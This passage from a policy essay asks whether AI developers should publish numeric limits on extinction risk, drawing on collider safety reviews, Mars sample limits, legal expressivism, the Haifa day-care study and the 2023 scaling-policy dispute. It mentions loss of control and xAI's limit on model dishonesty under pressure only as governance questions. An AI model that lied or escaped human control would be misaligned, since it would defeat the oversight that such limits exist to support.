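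These numbers are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it, and the true risk could be zero. They aren't tolerances either, because neither team named a probability at which Brookhaven should stop. But both teams called their bounds reassuring, which implies some view of how much risk is too much. In the first version of its paper, the Brookhaven panel wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent replied that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a one-in-10,000 bound on the risk of destroying the Earth.

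He later guessed at how the panel had gone wrong. On its most cautious assumptions in that first version, a near-certain disaster at RHIC would imply about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon over its lifetime. The chance that the Moon would survive them is

e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰,

which is zero for all practical purposes. This looks like overwhelming evidence of safety, but it only rules out a disaster that is close to certain. If the chance of disaster at RHIC is one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon falls to one, and the chance that the Moon survives is

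e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

A Moon that is still there is no surprise at those odds, so its survival says little against a one-in-10,000 risk.

The second team made a similar mistake when it wrote that its bound made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years each, and at a risk of two in 100 million per run, the bound would allow about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

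Kent then multiplied the bounds by the world's population, which was about six billion at the time. The second team's bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven panel's most cautious bound, one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. (Kent's published paper accidentally doubled this bound to two in 100,000, which gives 120,000 deaths. He corrected the error in 2015.) He thought a government would clearly not approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill exactly 120 people. He guessed that most people would set the limit somewhere below about ten deaths.

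The leader of the second team called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population. Kent's argument does rest on a value judgment that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives. He defended this as ordinary risk aversion, which also leads people to buy insurance. Anyone who rejects it needs another reason to think that two in 100 million is small enough. Kent complained that neither team had compared its figures with the limits used for other hazards.

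He made that comparison himself. British radiation policy did not allow a waste site to impose a risk above about one in a million per year of killing, in a typical case, around five people. Applying the same standard to six billion people gives

(10⁻⁶ × 5) ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year,

or one in a million billion. This still leaves out future generations. If ten billion people live at any one time, for 100 years each, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would cost about 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times as many as are alive at once, so the limit would fall to about 10⁻²² per year. Kent regarded this step as controversial, and he doubted that people would ever agree on one firm figure.

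Kent wanted people to debate acceptable levels of risk before anyone had an experiment to defend, with experts who had no stake in the result. Otherwise, he thought, the scientists a laboratory chose to consult would go on deciding by their own standards. His concern is close to the reverse of the normalization objection. He thought that scientists who called a risk low without comparing it to an existing threshold could look as if they were defending a decision already made.

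Several people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, privately discussed something like a limit. Under their "asteroid test", an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which Kent put at roughly one in a billion per year. He disliked the test, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that everyone dies eventually. He also thought that humanity could probably learn to deflect asteroids, in which case their risk is not a fixed baseline for excusing other risks.

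The panel responded to Kent's criticism by removing its reassuring descriptions of the bounds. In the revised paper, it wrote "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit" on the probability of catastrophe, and it rested its case on theory. As Kent understood it, the US government had by then authorized the experiments partly because of the first version, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek approval again. So a small published probability apparently helped a project go ahead, but it was a bound on the risk, and the officials who relied on it never had to say what bound would have been too high to approve.

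CERN's new safety review for its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) did not set an acceptable probability of disaster. Management commissioned the review before the collider began operating, from five physicists, four of whom worked in CERN's own theory division. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed. That is the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs on Earth, and there has been the equivalent of about 10³¹ across the visible universe, with no sign of disaster.

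One gap in this argument is that anything a cosmic ray creates tends to move away at high speed, while a black hole made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay in the Earth. Ellis and colleagues answered that very dense stars would stop even the fast ones, and that astronomers observe that such stars survive. They concluded that "there is no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC". The detailed study of black holes behind this part of the review took the same approach. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that the study layers several independent arguments, so that each one matters only if the previous one fails, but does not try to estimate the probability of disaster.

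CERN argued that its collider posed no threat, so it never had to ask the public to accept one. A critic who fears normalization would have little to object to in that. But outsiders could not tell what evidence would have led CERN to keep the collider switched off. For instance, Ellis and colleagues promised that the first thousand or so collisions of heavy nuclei would test an assumption behind their strangelet argument, but they didn't specify what CERN would do if the test failed. No one can tell, either, whether physicists became more tolerant of risk between RHIC and the LHC. They approved a more powerful machine, but they also had years of RHIC data that made strangelets look less likely.

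### Samples from Mars

The clearest public numeric limit comes from planetary protection, the practice of keeping spacecraft from carrying life between worlds. A mission that brings back Martian rock should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of releasing an unsterilized particle into Earth's environment. Specialists who advise the space agencies developed this limit, and engineers use it to design the containers, seals and landing capsule.

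Releasing a particle is not the same as causing a catastrophe, though. The particle would also have to contain something alive, which would have to survive here, spread and do enormous harm. In symbols,

P(catastrophe) = P(release) × P(catastrophe, given a release).

Suppose, only to show the arithmetic, that one release in 1,000 would lead to a global catastrophe. A mission at the limit would then carry a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. Nobody knows the true figure, because nobody knows whether there is life on Mars. The requirement therefore limits the chance of release, which engineers can analyze. The chance of catastrophe cannot be higher than the chance of release, so the limit works without agreement on how dangerous Martian life might be.

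The Mars requirement is somewhat like the capability thresholds that AI companies use. Both stand in for a risk that is hard to estimate, but the Mars requirement includes a probability. It could be written without declaring any chance of human extinction acceptable, and a member of the public who reads it will probably picture a leaking container rather than human extinction.

Nobody has yet brought a sample back from Mars, so no agency has had to choose between flying a finished spacecraft and keeping to its risk limit. According to the drift version of the objection, trouble would come when an agency faces that choice.

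None of the three cases includes a published limit on the chance of human extinction that somebody later had to keep, raise or abandon, so they can't show whether such a limit would drift upward or make people more relaxed about extinction. They do show that large projects can go ahead without one, as both colliders did, and that scientists can still decide privately that a risk is small enough. These lessons apply only partly to AI. Most of the physicists involved thought the true risk was zero or nearly so, and they had strong theories and billions of years of natural collisions to support them. Many AI researchers think their own field's risk is far from zero, and there is no comparable natural record of advanced AI systems.

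### The "Compton constant"

Compton's number has since come up in the debate about AI. In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for stricter control of AI, proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a very powerful AI system. He wanted them to do this before building the system, as the Los Alamos physicists had checked their bomb before testing it. He hoped that if several companies arrived at alarming figures, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules.

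Tegmark's constant is an estimate, like the calculation in Buck's story. In her version, Compton also had a limit, and the calculation mattered because he would have stopped if the result had exceeded it.

The precedent is also a little awkward for him, because the physicists settled the matter by showing that burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it, not by calculating a probability. Later experiments strengthened that conclusion. AI researchers have no such energy balance to calculate, so a Compton constant would rest much more on judgment.

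Still, Tegmark uses the number as Dudley did in 1975, to argue that a danger deserves more attention. People who object to numeric limits need not object to that, but they would object if a regulator set a maximum allowed value for Tegmark's constant.

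## Does stating a limit express approval of the deaths it allows?

Before OpenAI released GPT-5, a writer on an online forum suggested that about a one-in-10,000 chance of human extinction would be acceptable for each new GPT model, given the benefits of AI. The writer guessed that GPT-5 would carry roughly that much risk and was content for OpenAI to release it and then pause. Another participant found this wild and did the multiplication:

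0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 expected deaths.

This person added that anyone who thought GPT-5 was worth that many lives must have high hopes for it. A third participant found the conversion unhelpful because AI might also reduce other extinction risks, which would put enormous numbers of lives on both sides of the comparison.

None of them disputed the estimate, but they disagreed about what the first writer had agreed to. "A one-in-10,000 chance" sounds careful, while the same policy described as "800,000 deaths" sounds like a massacre. According to the expressive version of the objection, the second description shows what was wrong with the first, because to state the limit is to approve of the deaths. Whether that is right depends on how a rule can express approval, which legal philosophers have debated in some detail.

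### How a rule expresses an attitude

Anderson, a philosopher, and Pildes, a law professor, argue in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000) that a rule expresses an attitude toward people through which reasons it allows for which actions. People express attitudes in the same way. Suppose one man doesn't visit his mother in the hospital because he has a contagious illness, and another doesn't visit his because he finds hospitals unpleasant. They do the same thing, but only the second man is callous. Avoiding unpleasantness is a good reason to turn off the television, but he is wrong to treat it as a good enough reason not to visit his mother.

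The author's feelings don't settle which attitude a limit expresses. Anderson and Pildes imagine legislators who deny black citizens the vote only to please white constituents. The law expresses contempt even if no legislator feels any. People can also express an attitude through thoughtlessness, like teenagers who honk a car horn at night to call a friend and forget about the neighbors.

The people an act is directed at can be wrong about what it expresses, and so can the majority. American men once routinely complimented female colleagues on their looks, and most people thought this respectful. Anderson and Pildes argue that it was insulting even then, because it broke the rules of professional conduct that men followed with one another and fitted a long history of keeping women out of responsible jobs. To find an act's public meaning, an interpreter has to consider how it fits with the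 community's other practices and its history. The community need not have noticed that meaning yet, but it must be able to recognize it after honest self-examination.

On this account, companies and governments can also express attitudes if their members are jointly committed to expressing them as a body. For example, the neighbors on a street might all dislike one resident but agree that their block association will ignore personal dislikes. The association can then be friendly to someone whom every member dislikes. Similarly, a board of directors could express indifference to human extinction even if every director is privately very worried about it.

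This helps the critic, because a company can't cancel the meaning of its limit by adding that it takes extinction very seriously. But the theory gives less support to the rest of the objection. Extinction would be an unintended side effect of training a model, and Anderson and Pildes deal with side effects in a footnote. They write that a goal may justify an act only if the act has no unintended consequences that ought to weigh decisively against it. A numeric limit is one way to spell out that condition. Unlike a company with no limit, a company with a limit of one in a million has committed itself to treating any larger chance of extinction as a decisive reason to stop, however much money the model would make.

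A bare number leaves out the goal, though, and we can't use the theory to judge the attitude without knowing the goal. Accepting a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to cure malaria expresses something different from accepting the same chance to sell more advertising. The forum writer at least mentioned the benefits of AI. A company that applied one limit to every model, regardless of purpose, would be more open to the charge that it had stopped asking what could justify the risk.

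Anderson and Pildes also reject the idea that people should care about expression instead of results. They compare expressive principles to the rules of grammar, which govern how we speak, though we don't speak in order to form correct sentences. We show concern for people largely by pursuing what is good for them. So if publishing a limit would stop a reckless training run, a regulator who refused to publish it because it sounded cold would also fail to show concern.

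### Does the meaning matter in its own right?

Matthew Adler, another legal scholar, doubts that official statements have any moral weight beyond their effects. In *Expressive theories of law*, he points out that a utilitarian can agree that an official ought to say something if saying it will best satisfy people's preferences. An expressive theory has to claim that the words also matter apart from what they cause, and Adler argues that no such theory is persuasive.

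Koppelman (2001), in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*, describes how Adler begins with a simple utilitarian morality and improves it in stages, first adding moral considerations that utilitarians leave out and then specifically political ones. Adler never finds that he needs to count expression as a harm in itself. If a government brands a group as inferior, the group may lose self-respect, social standing or access to good things, but those are consequences of the branding and may not follow in a particular case.

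If Adler is right, the expressive version of the objection isn't enough by itself. A limit wouldn't wrong anyone if it didn't change anyone's behavior or hurt anyone, so the critic would have to show that publishing it leads developers to take more risk or boards to raise the limit later.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who had been sympathetic to expressive theories, moved somewhat in this direction. He had suggested that a society might insist on an antidiscrimination law for expressive reasons, even without knowing whether it helped anyone. By 1996 he was more doubtful. His example was emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Some people object that the permits treat clean air as an ordinary good with a price, a complaint similar to Beck's about permitted doses of poison. Sunstein didn't find this objection convincing if trading could save billions of dollars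 and protect the environment equally well. He still believed that a law's meaning can change social norms, so officials should be careful about what they communicate, but that is a claim about consequences and needs evidence.

Koppelman answers Adler with a story about a racist king called Rex. Rex stamps the official papers of his black and Jewish subjects in large red letters, fines them for walking in the parks and issues proclamations of their inferiority. Nobody else shares his views, and everybody, including the targets, thinks he is an idiot. A private fund repays all the fines, so his laws do no tangible damage. Adler's view seems to imply that Rex's black and Jewish subjects have nothing to complain about, but Koppelman thinks they obviously do.

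Koppelman adds a true story that Thurgood Marshall, the first black justice of the US Supreme Court, liked to tell. Some tourists wandered into the justices' private elevator, saw a black man standing there and asked him for the first floor. Marshall played along and pretended to operate the elevator. He seems to have enjoyed the episode and each retelling. Koppelman argues that the tourists still insulted him and would have had good reason to apologize. Drawing on Rousseau and Hegel, he holds that people have a basic need for others to recognize their worth. He says Adler wrongly treats this need as one preference among many, like a taste for chocolate ice cream.

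This is a plausible answer to Adler, but it is hard to apply to extinction. Rex ranks some of his subjects below others, while directors who set a limit on extinction risk rank nobody, since they would die with everyone else. The insult might be that a handful of people decided for eight billion others without asking them, and expected to keep much of the profit. Deciding in private would be at least as insulting.

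The same difficulty arises in an exchange between the two sides. In *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, Adler explained that he had criticized only theories about linguistic meaning, that is, what a sentence means or what a speaker means by it. He neither attacked nor endorsed Anderson and Pildes's broader theory, in which people can express an attitude without saying anything. In their example, a shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, though she does not want to communicate it.

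A critic of numeric limits could be objecting to the announcement or to the attitude behind it. An objection to the announcement concerns linguistic meaning, so the critic has to show, against Adler, that the words matter apart from their effects. Adler's argument doesn't apply if the objection is to the attitude. But a developer who quietly decides that a model is safe enough and releases it has expressed the same attitude, like the shoplifter, so the critic would have no special reason to object to publishing the number.

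Anderson and Pildes think that communicating a bad attitude can add a further wrong. Neighbors who carelessly toss beer bottles on your lawn are rude, but neighbors who dump them there conspicuously, to show you that they are your enemies, have done something worse. Publishing a limit could add a wrong in the same way if the company did it to show how little it cared what anyone thought. But a company that publishes its limit so that outsiders can hold it to the number is communicating nearly the opposite attitude.

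Even the theory's sympathizers think its foundations need work. Koppelman cites the legal scholars Steven Smith and Deborah Hellman, who complained that Anderson and Pildes explain what expression is without showing why it should matter in its own right. A critic who relies only on the expressive version of the objection therefore depends on a disputed theory, and on a reading of it that Anderson and Pildes might not share.

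### Acceptable, tolerable and intolerable

Regulators have faced this objection before and have mostly answered it through their choice of words. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on the "tolerable" levels of risk to workers and the public. In response, the agency published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

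The agency described this use of the word as new. It wrote that people had previously tended to leave the size of industrial risks to experts, some of whom believed that public discussion merely provoked objections to things that didn't really bother anyone. Layfield wanted the evaluation of risk to be based on public opinion, but thought the public had too little information to form one. So the British figures came from an effort to let people debate nuclear risk, not to reassure them. Only 24 organizations and individuals had sent in comments by July 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the record of parliamentary proceedings.

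The Health and Safety Executive distinguished "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. Accepting a risk means being "prepared to take it pretty well as it is", while tolerating it means living with it for certain benefits, "in the confidence that it is being properly controlled", and continuing to review it and reduce it where possible. The concept of tolerability is still central to how the Office for Nuclear Regulation makes decisions.

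The distinction between setting a limit and approving of the deaths it allows is more than a matter of wording if the regulator enforces it. "Never go ahead above one in a million" sets a condition that a project must meet, but a project that meets it can still be a bad idea. "Go ahead whenever the risk is below one in a million" makes the condition sufficient. Only the second rule amounts to approval of everything under the line. Similarly, a speed limit of 70 miles per hour doesn't mean that drivers should go 70 in fog. A developer could write its limit as a necessary condition and add a duty, like that of British nuclear operators, to keep reducing risk below the line.

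But a developer that borrowed the word "tolerable" would also have to meet the conditions that come with it. One is confidence that somebody is properly controlling the risk, which a developer can hardly assume at the outset, because AI systems escape human control in many of the scenarios that people fear most. Another is that the final judgment belongs to the people who have to bear the risk, not to experts alone, as the Health and Safety Executive wrote. By that standard, a company could say what risk it was willing to impose but couldn't declare that risk tolerable on everyone else's behalf.

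International agreements on AI have used both kinds of wording. In their Seoul commitments, the companies used "intolerable" to describe what they would refuse. Koessler and colleagues report that governments at the same summit said they intended to identify thresholds at which risks would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations", which doesn't commit anyone to a view of what is tolerable. By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to set clear and measurable thresholds for "acceptable" systemic risk, justify them and leave a safety margin for uncertainty, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary.

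Someone who dislikes the word "acceptable" should prefer the Seoul text to the European code, but the code asks much more of companies. A company could satisfy the Seoul wording with a page of qualitative description. Koessler and colleagues note that companies sometimes call their limit on business risks a "risk appetite". That term is worse than the wording of either text, and nobody should use it about human extinction.

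A company can also express acceptance of harm without using a number. In 2018 Google said that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues read this as a very vague risk threshold. Google was accepting some harm, so a critic who objects when a company declares any harm acceptable should also object to this statement and to most of the safety policies companies have published since.

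The consequences of exceeding a limit probably affect its meaning at least as much. Dan Kahan, a law professor whose work Adler discusses, argued that prison clearly condemns a crime, whereas a fine can suggest that the offender may do it again for a fee. If a developer that exceeded its limit paid a small fine and carried on, people would reasonably conclude that developers may exceed the limit as long as they pay. They would have much less reason to think so if a regulator shut the project down.

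### When nobody is left to object

When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for power plants in 1986, it responded to the charge of approving deaths by insisting that it was discussing acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths. People make the same distinction in ordinary life. Parents who drive their daughter to school accept a small risk that she will die in a crash, but if she died, nobody would tell them that they had accepted her death.

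Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies risk, has argued that people accept options and never risks alone. A patient who agrees to an operation with a one-in-10,000 chance of death has accepted the operation, and would switch to an equally good one with half the risk.

By Fischhoff's argument, a company can publish a limit without approving of any of the risk below it. But the argument also suggests that a limit is incomplete without the alternatives. A one-in-a-million risk might be reasonable if the alternative were a worse danger, but indefensible if the alternative were waiting two years.

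The distinction between accepting a risk and accepting a death still holds when the harm is extinction, at least in logic. What people accept depends on what they think and do beforehand, not on whether anyone survives to regret it. The parents in the car would not have accepted their daughter's death even if they were certain to die in the same crash.

But much of what makes the distinction believable happens after a crash, when inquiries, compensation and rule changes show that nobody regarded the deaths as an acceptable exchange for the benefits. On Anderson and Pildes's account, such practices help determine what a limit means. Since none of them could follow extinction, a developer would have to show the same thing in advance, for instance by letting outsiders stop a project, investigating near misses as if they had been disasters, and asking the public before setting the number. It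 could also share the benefits beforehand, though that would do nothing for the people who would never be born.

### Why explicit calculation makes people angry

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues have studied taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs something people hold sacred, such as a life, against money. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for an operation to save a young boy and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him if he spent it on the other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he did so at once. When he had to choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time.

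The economist Kip Viscusi found something similar when he asked mock jurors to judge companies that had sold cars without a possible safety improvement. The jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save, which is the kind of careful analysis regulators expect of one another.

These results support one part of the expressive version. Many people take explicit calculation about deaths as a sign of callousness, and a company that published a limit on extinction risk should expect some of them to be furious. Their anger is evidence about how publishing the limit fits with other things they value, but it doesn't prove them right, because the audience doesn't settle the public meaning of an act.

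The jurors' reaction also counts against the claim that numbers make harm seem normal. If the calculation had made the deaths look like ordinary business, the jurors should have been more lenient, but they were harsher. A critic can't easily argue both that a published limit would horrify the public and that it would make the public complacent.

The critic could reply that the horror wears off, or that different people are involved. Jurors see the calculation once, whereas directors would work with the limit every week, and people who punish a carmaker continue to drive. These are fair points, but they concern habit and behavior over time, which experiments on first reactions can't measure.

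Tetlock's two versions of the hospital story may also explain the disagreement on the forum. Someone who thinks a new model means trading lives for convenience or profit sees a taboo trade-off and finds the calculation itself repellent. The participant who said that AI might reduce other extinction risks was describing a choice that could save or lose lives either way, where careful weighing looks responsible. Companies have an interest in the second description, so outsiders should ask for evidence that AI would actually save those lives.

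### How one AI company's number reads

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a risk management framework with two numerical limits. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company's models would answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. To limit the risk of losing control of its models, xAI would keep their dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

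Both are limits on test scores, not on the probability of a disaster, but they show how differently readers can take two ceilings. "Less than one in 20" sounds like a restriction, while "less than one in two" sounds like permission to lie almost half the time. MASK deliberately puts models under pressure and doesn't measure how often they lie in ordinary use, but a reader who didn't know this could easily conclude that xAI had a relaxed attitude to dishonesty.

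The Future of Life Institute complained instead that xAI had not tied the limits to any specific threat scenario or safeguard. The framework mentioned safety training, instructions to the model, and filters on inputs and outputs, but it didn't specify how a score would trigger or change any of them. An outsider could therefore see how much dishonesty on the test xAI would accept, but not which protections a worse score would trigger or how a score of 49% related to the danger of losing control.

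Specialists at one organization wrote this assessment, so it reveals little about how the public would react. It does suggest that experienced readers judge a limit by the reasons and plans given with it. If xAI had explained why it chose one in two and what it would do as a model approached that score, the same limit would have been much harder to mistake for approval.

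## Does a published limit give developers permission to proceed?

According to the permission version of the objection, a published limit makes a dangerous AI model much easier for a company to defend, so companies will build models they would otherwise have had to abandon. Suppose legislators hold a hearing about a model when no limit exists. They ask the company's chief executive why anyone should build a system that might kill everybody, and the executive has to discuss the benefits, the alternatives and who agreed to the risk. If a regulator has already published a limit of one in a million per year, the legislators instead ask whether the model is under the limit, and the executive says yes and hands over a report.

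### How a limit could become a license

The limit changes who can take part in the argument. Any citizen can have a view on whether a company should build something, but only specialists can say whether its risk is below one in a million, and many of those specialists work for the companies. Opponents who can't dispute a risk model have to hire someone who can, or drop out. Winner had the same worry about environmental groups that agreed to argue about risk.

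A company that has stayed under an official limit can defend itself to journalists, investors and perhaps a court by saying it did everything the rules required. Courts often treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care, but not as conclusive evidence, and nobody enforces that distinction in public debate.

A published limit also divides responsibility among people who each did their own job, so nobody has to admit to having decided to risk human extinction. If a regulator chose the limit, the company can say that the regulator decided what was safe enough. The regulator can reply that it only chose the limit, and that the company's consultants estimated the risk. The consultants can say that they only produced the estimate.

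All this gives the company a *social license*, the informal public acceptance that lets a company or an industry operate without constant protests, boycotts and demands for new laws. The phrase spread from mining, where companies with valid permits found that angry neighbors could still stop a mine. No one issues or revokes a social license the way a government does a permit, so it is hard to tell whether a company has one or what would make the company lose it.

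A limit that a company writes for itself is a weak defense against criticism, because everyone can see who chose it, but one that an independent regulator adopts after public hearings is much stronger. Reforms that make a limit more legitimate therefore also strengthen the developer's defense. This is fine if the project is safe, since licensing systems exist to let safe projects go ahead. The critic has to show that the license would allow projects that are too dangerous.

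### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known evidence that a rule can encourage what it is supposed to discourage comes from day-care centers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children. After four weeks, six centers chosen at random posted a notice that parents more than ten minutes late would pay 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70. The other four introduced no fine. The fine was small compared with a babysitter's wage of 15 to 20 shekels an hour or a parking ticket of 75 shekels.

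The six centers averaged 8 late arrivals each per week before the fine and about 16 during its 12 weeks. They then dropped the fine without explanation, and the average over the last four weeks was about 19. In the four centers without a fine, the average drifted down from 10 to about 8. The six centers had about 34 children each, so even after lateness doubled, roughly nine in ten pickups were on time.

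Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not decide between them. One is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract didn't specify what would happen if they were late, so they may have feared something serious, such as the center refusing to keep their child. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. They still knew this after the fine ended, which would explain why they didn't go back to their old habits.

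The other explanation is about social norms. At first, parents may have seen the teacher who stayed late as doing them a favor, and people try not to abuse a favor. Once lateness had a price, it became a service they could buy whenever it was convenient. Another of the pair's experiments fits this explanation: people who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an intelligence test did worse than people who hadn't been told about any payment per answer. But to explain the last four weeks, the norm explanation must also assume that people keep treating something as a commodity after its price drops to zero.

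If the norm explanation is right, a published limit on AI risk might do harm by removing shame. Engineers who felt uneasy about risking everyone's lives might feel that staying under the limit made the risk acceptable. If the information explanation is right, the effect depends on what developers learn from the limit. At present, developers can't be sure what would provoke a government into shutting them down. A limit would reassure them only if the penalty for breaking it were trivial.

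Ariel Rubinstein, an Israeli game theorist, found it hard to believe that the study had gone as described. In the passages of his critique that Econlib reprinted in October 2005, he complained that nobody had tried to check the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. He blamed the journal's referees, the behavioral economists who had publicized the result without examining it, and himself, because he had known about the faulty procedure and hadn't written a comment.

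Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) answered in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* with a new study that included changes Rubinstein had suggested. This time, the managers agreed that Rubinstein could telephone them. The study again covered ten centers, six of them with a 10-shekel fine. Lateness again rose when the fine began, and it rose further after the fine ended. The new study also tracked individual families, and lateness increased more among those who had been late most often before the fine. If developers behave the same way, the least careful companies would make the most use of a lenient limit.

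Independent support is weaker. Other researchers later asked people in an online survey how they would behave at a similar day-care center. A fine made respondents less willing to be late, and their willingness returned to its original level when the fine ended. A second survey, about reporting income to the tax authorities, gave the same result. These surveys can't refute a field study, because people may predict their own behavior badly and their answers don't keep a real teacher waiting. Still, both field studies come from the same two researchers, Gneezy and Rustichini. The effect was probably real in those centers, but it doesn't show that rules generally backfire, and the two did not claim that every fine would.

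### Fines, permits and prohibitions

As Kahan noted, a fine can let people continue for a fee, but a limit on extinction risk is meant to prohibit any risk above the number. The closest day-care rule would expel the child of any parent who came late more than, say, twice a month. The Haifa experiment didn't test such a rule. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough penalty would eventually reduce lateness. They had the impression that few parents came late to American centers with higher charges that grew with the delay, though they hadn't measured this.

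A limit does, however, permit risks below the number, and the grace period in the Haifa notice resembles this much more than the fine does. The centers closed at 4:00, but the fine applied only after 4:10, so parents learned from the notice that they could be up to ten minutes late for free. If parents who used to come at 3:58 had started coming at 4:09, this would be good evidence for the permission version. The published figures can't show whether this happened, because they count late arrivals but not how late each one was. The equivalent in AI would be a company whose model carried a risk of one in ten million and which dropped some expensive safeguards after learning that the limit was one in a million. A duty to keep reducing risk below the limit, like the one British nuclear operators have, would forbid this.

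Steven Kelman, a political scientist, and Michael Sandel, a philosopher, made a similar argument about pollution. A government that fines a factory for dumping waste marks the dumping as wrong, but if it charges a fee or sells a permit instead, dumping becomes an ordinary business expense and loses its stigma. They worried that companies would then feel less obliged to stop polluting, and that the public would feel less entitled to demand that they stop.

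Economists, much like Sunstein, replied that what matters is how clean the air gets. In a trading scheme, the government caps total pollution. Companies that can cut their emissions cheaply do most of the cutting, so the same spending allows a lower cap. Many economists also saw little point in stigmatizing every ton of pollution, because some of it comes from heating homes and other activities that nobody wants to ban.

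The economists' reply works only if the cap holds. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions, but no instrument can measure extinction risk, so a limit could remove the stigma without achieving the reduction that was supposed to make up for it. On the other hand, a limit can remove only stigma that already exists. Frontier developers advertise their models and raise money openly, so any shame they feel about risking extinction isn't stopping them now.

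### The 2023 dispute over scaling policies

The closest thing to a test case in AI came in the fall of 2023. Anthropic had just published a "responsible scaling policy", committing it to stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, was urging other companies to write similar policies. Under its template, companies would specify which dangerous abilities would make further scaling unsafe, how they would test for them, and whether they were ready to pause if they couldn't improve their protections in time. These policies set capability thresholds, not numeric limits on risk.

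Remmelt Ellen and Greg Colbourn, who both wanted companies to stop scaling, called the policies *safety-washing*, or presenting business as usual as safety work. Ellen thought Anthropic's policy in effect permitted the company to continue as long as its own staff and trustees didn't consider the risk of catastrophe too high. He feared companies would lobby governments to adopt the same framework, which would make the public feel safe without making it safer. Colbourn said nobody could scale "responsibly" if doing so exposed the world to a 10–25% risk of extinction. He wanted scaling to resume only after a global democratic mandate or a worldwide consensus that it was safe.

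Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that any pause needs a condition for ending it, and that a scaling policy provides one clear enough for a government to adopt. He expected that putting such policies into law would make stricter rules easier to pass later. Christiano also thought the policies could become the basis for effective regulation. The critics instead expected governments to accept the policies as a substitute for stronger restraint.

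Hubinger added that he would rather rely on rigorous technical standards than trust the average voter worldwide to judge whether more scaling was safe. This is a reasonable view of who understands the technology, but it changes the question by moving the decision from the public to specialists, as the permission version of the objection predicts. Colbourn conceded that he had meant a consensus of experts, but he still expected the public to tolerate much less risk than the experts would.

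Another critic, defending that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause, objected to the assumption that a pause would be temporary. A company that pauses "until" it believes things are safe is under the same competitive pressure to resume as it was to scale. Numeric limits can rest on the same assumption. Koessler and colleagues write that in other industries, a company whose estimated risk is above the limit adds safety measures and estimates the risk again. As they describe it, the process ends only when the estimate falls below the limit, so somebody has to add a point at which the company gives up.

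Simeon Campos, who later led the work on a framework that starts from a risk tolerance, made almost the opposite complaint about the scaling policies, that they contained no explicit limit. Anthropic's policy called it "unlikely" that models in one category, ASL-3, could survive on their own in the outside world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in 1,000. If a company calls a disaster unlikely and it happens anyway, outsiders can't tell whether the company managed the risk badly or was unlucky. He suggested that "catastrophic scaling" would be a more honest name than "responsible scaling" if a company couldn't rule out a 1% chance of extinction.

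Campos also objected to an exception in the Alignment Research Center's version, a weaker form of which Anthropic had adopted. The exception mentioned no number, but it gave a company permission to go ahead with a dangerous system if it feared that less careful rivals would otherwise do so first. He called this the "white knight clause" and observed that every leading company considers itself one of the good ones.

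People who fear that safety policies give companies a license therefore disagree about whether numbers would help. Campos thought that vague words gave the license and that a number could take it away. Ellen and Colbourn objected to letting the companies continue at all, and a number would probably not have satisfied them. Their complaint supports part of the permission version, because it shows that a published safety standard can look like cover for its author. But the documents they attacked had no limit on risk, so a number can't have caused the problem. Nor did anyone in the dispute identify a model that a company built because it had a scaling policy. (Companies have since revised these policies, which is more relevant to the drift version.)

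### What a strict limit would forbid

The main reply to the permission version is that a strict limit would stop the projects its critics are worried about. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction over the next ten years, a figure well within the range of AI researchers' own guesses. If the risk *p* is the same every year, then

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *p* ≈ 0.0105, or 1.05% per year.

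Compare this with a limit of one in a million per year:

0.0105 ÷ 0.000001 ≈ 10,500.

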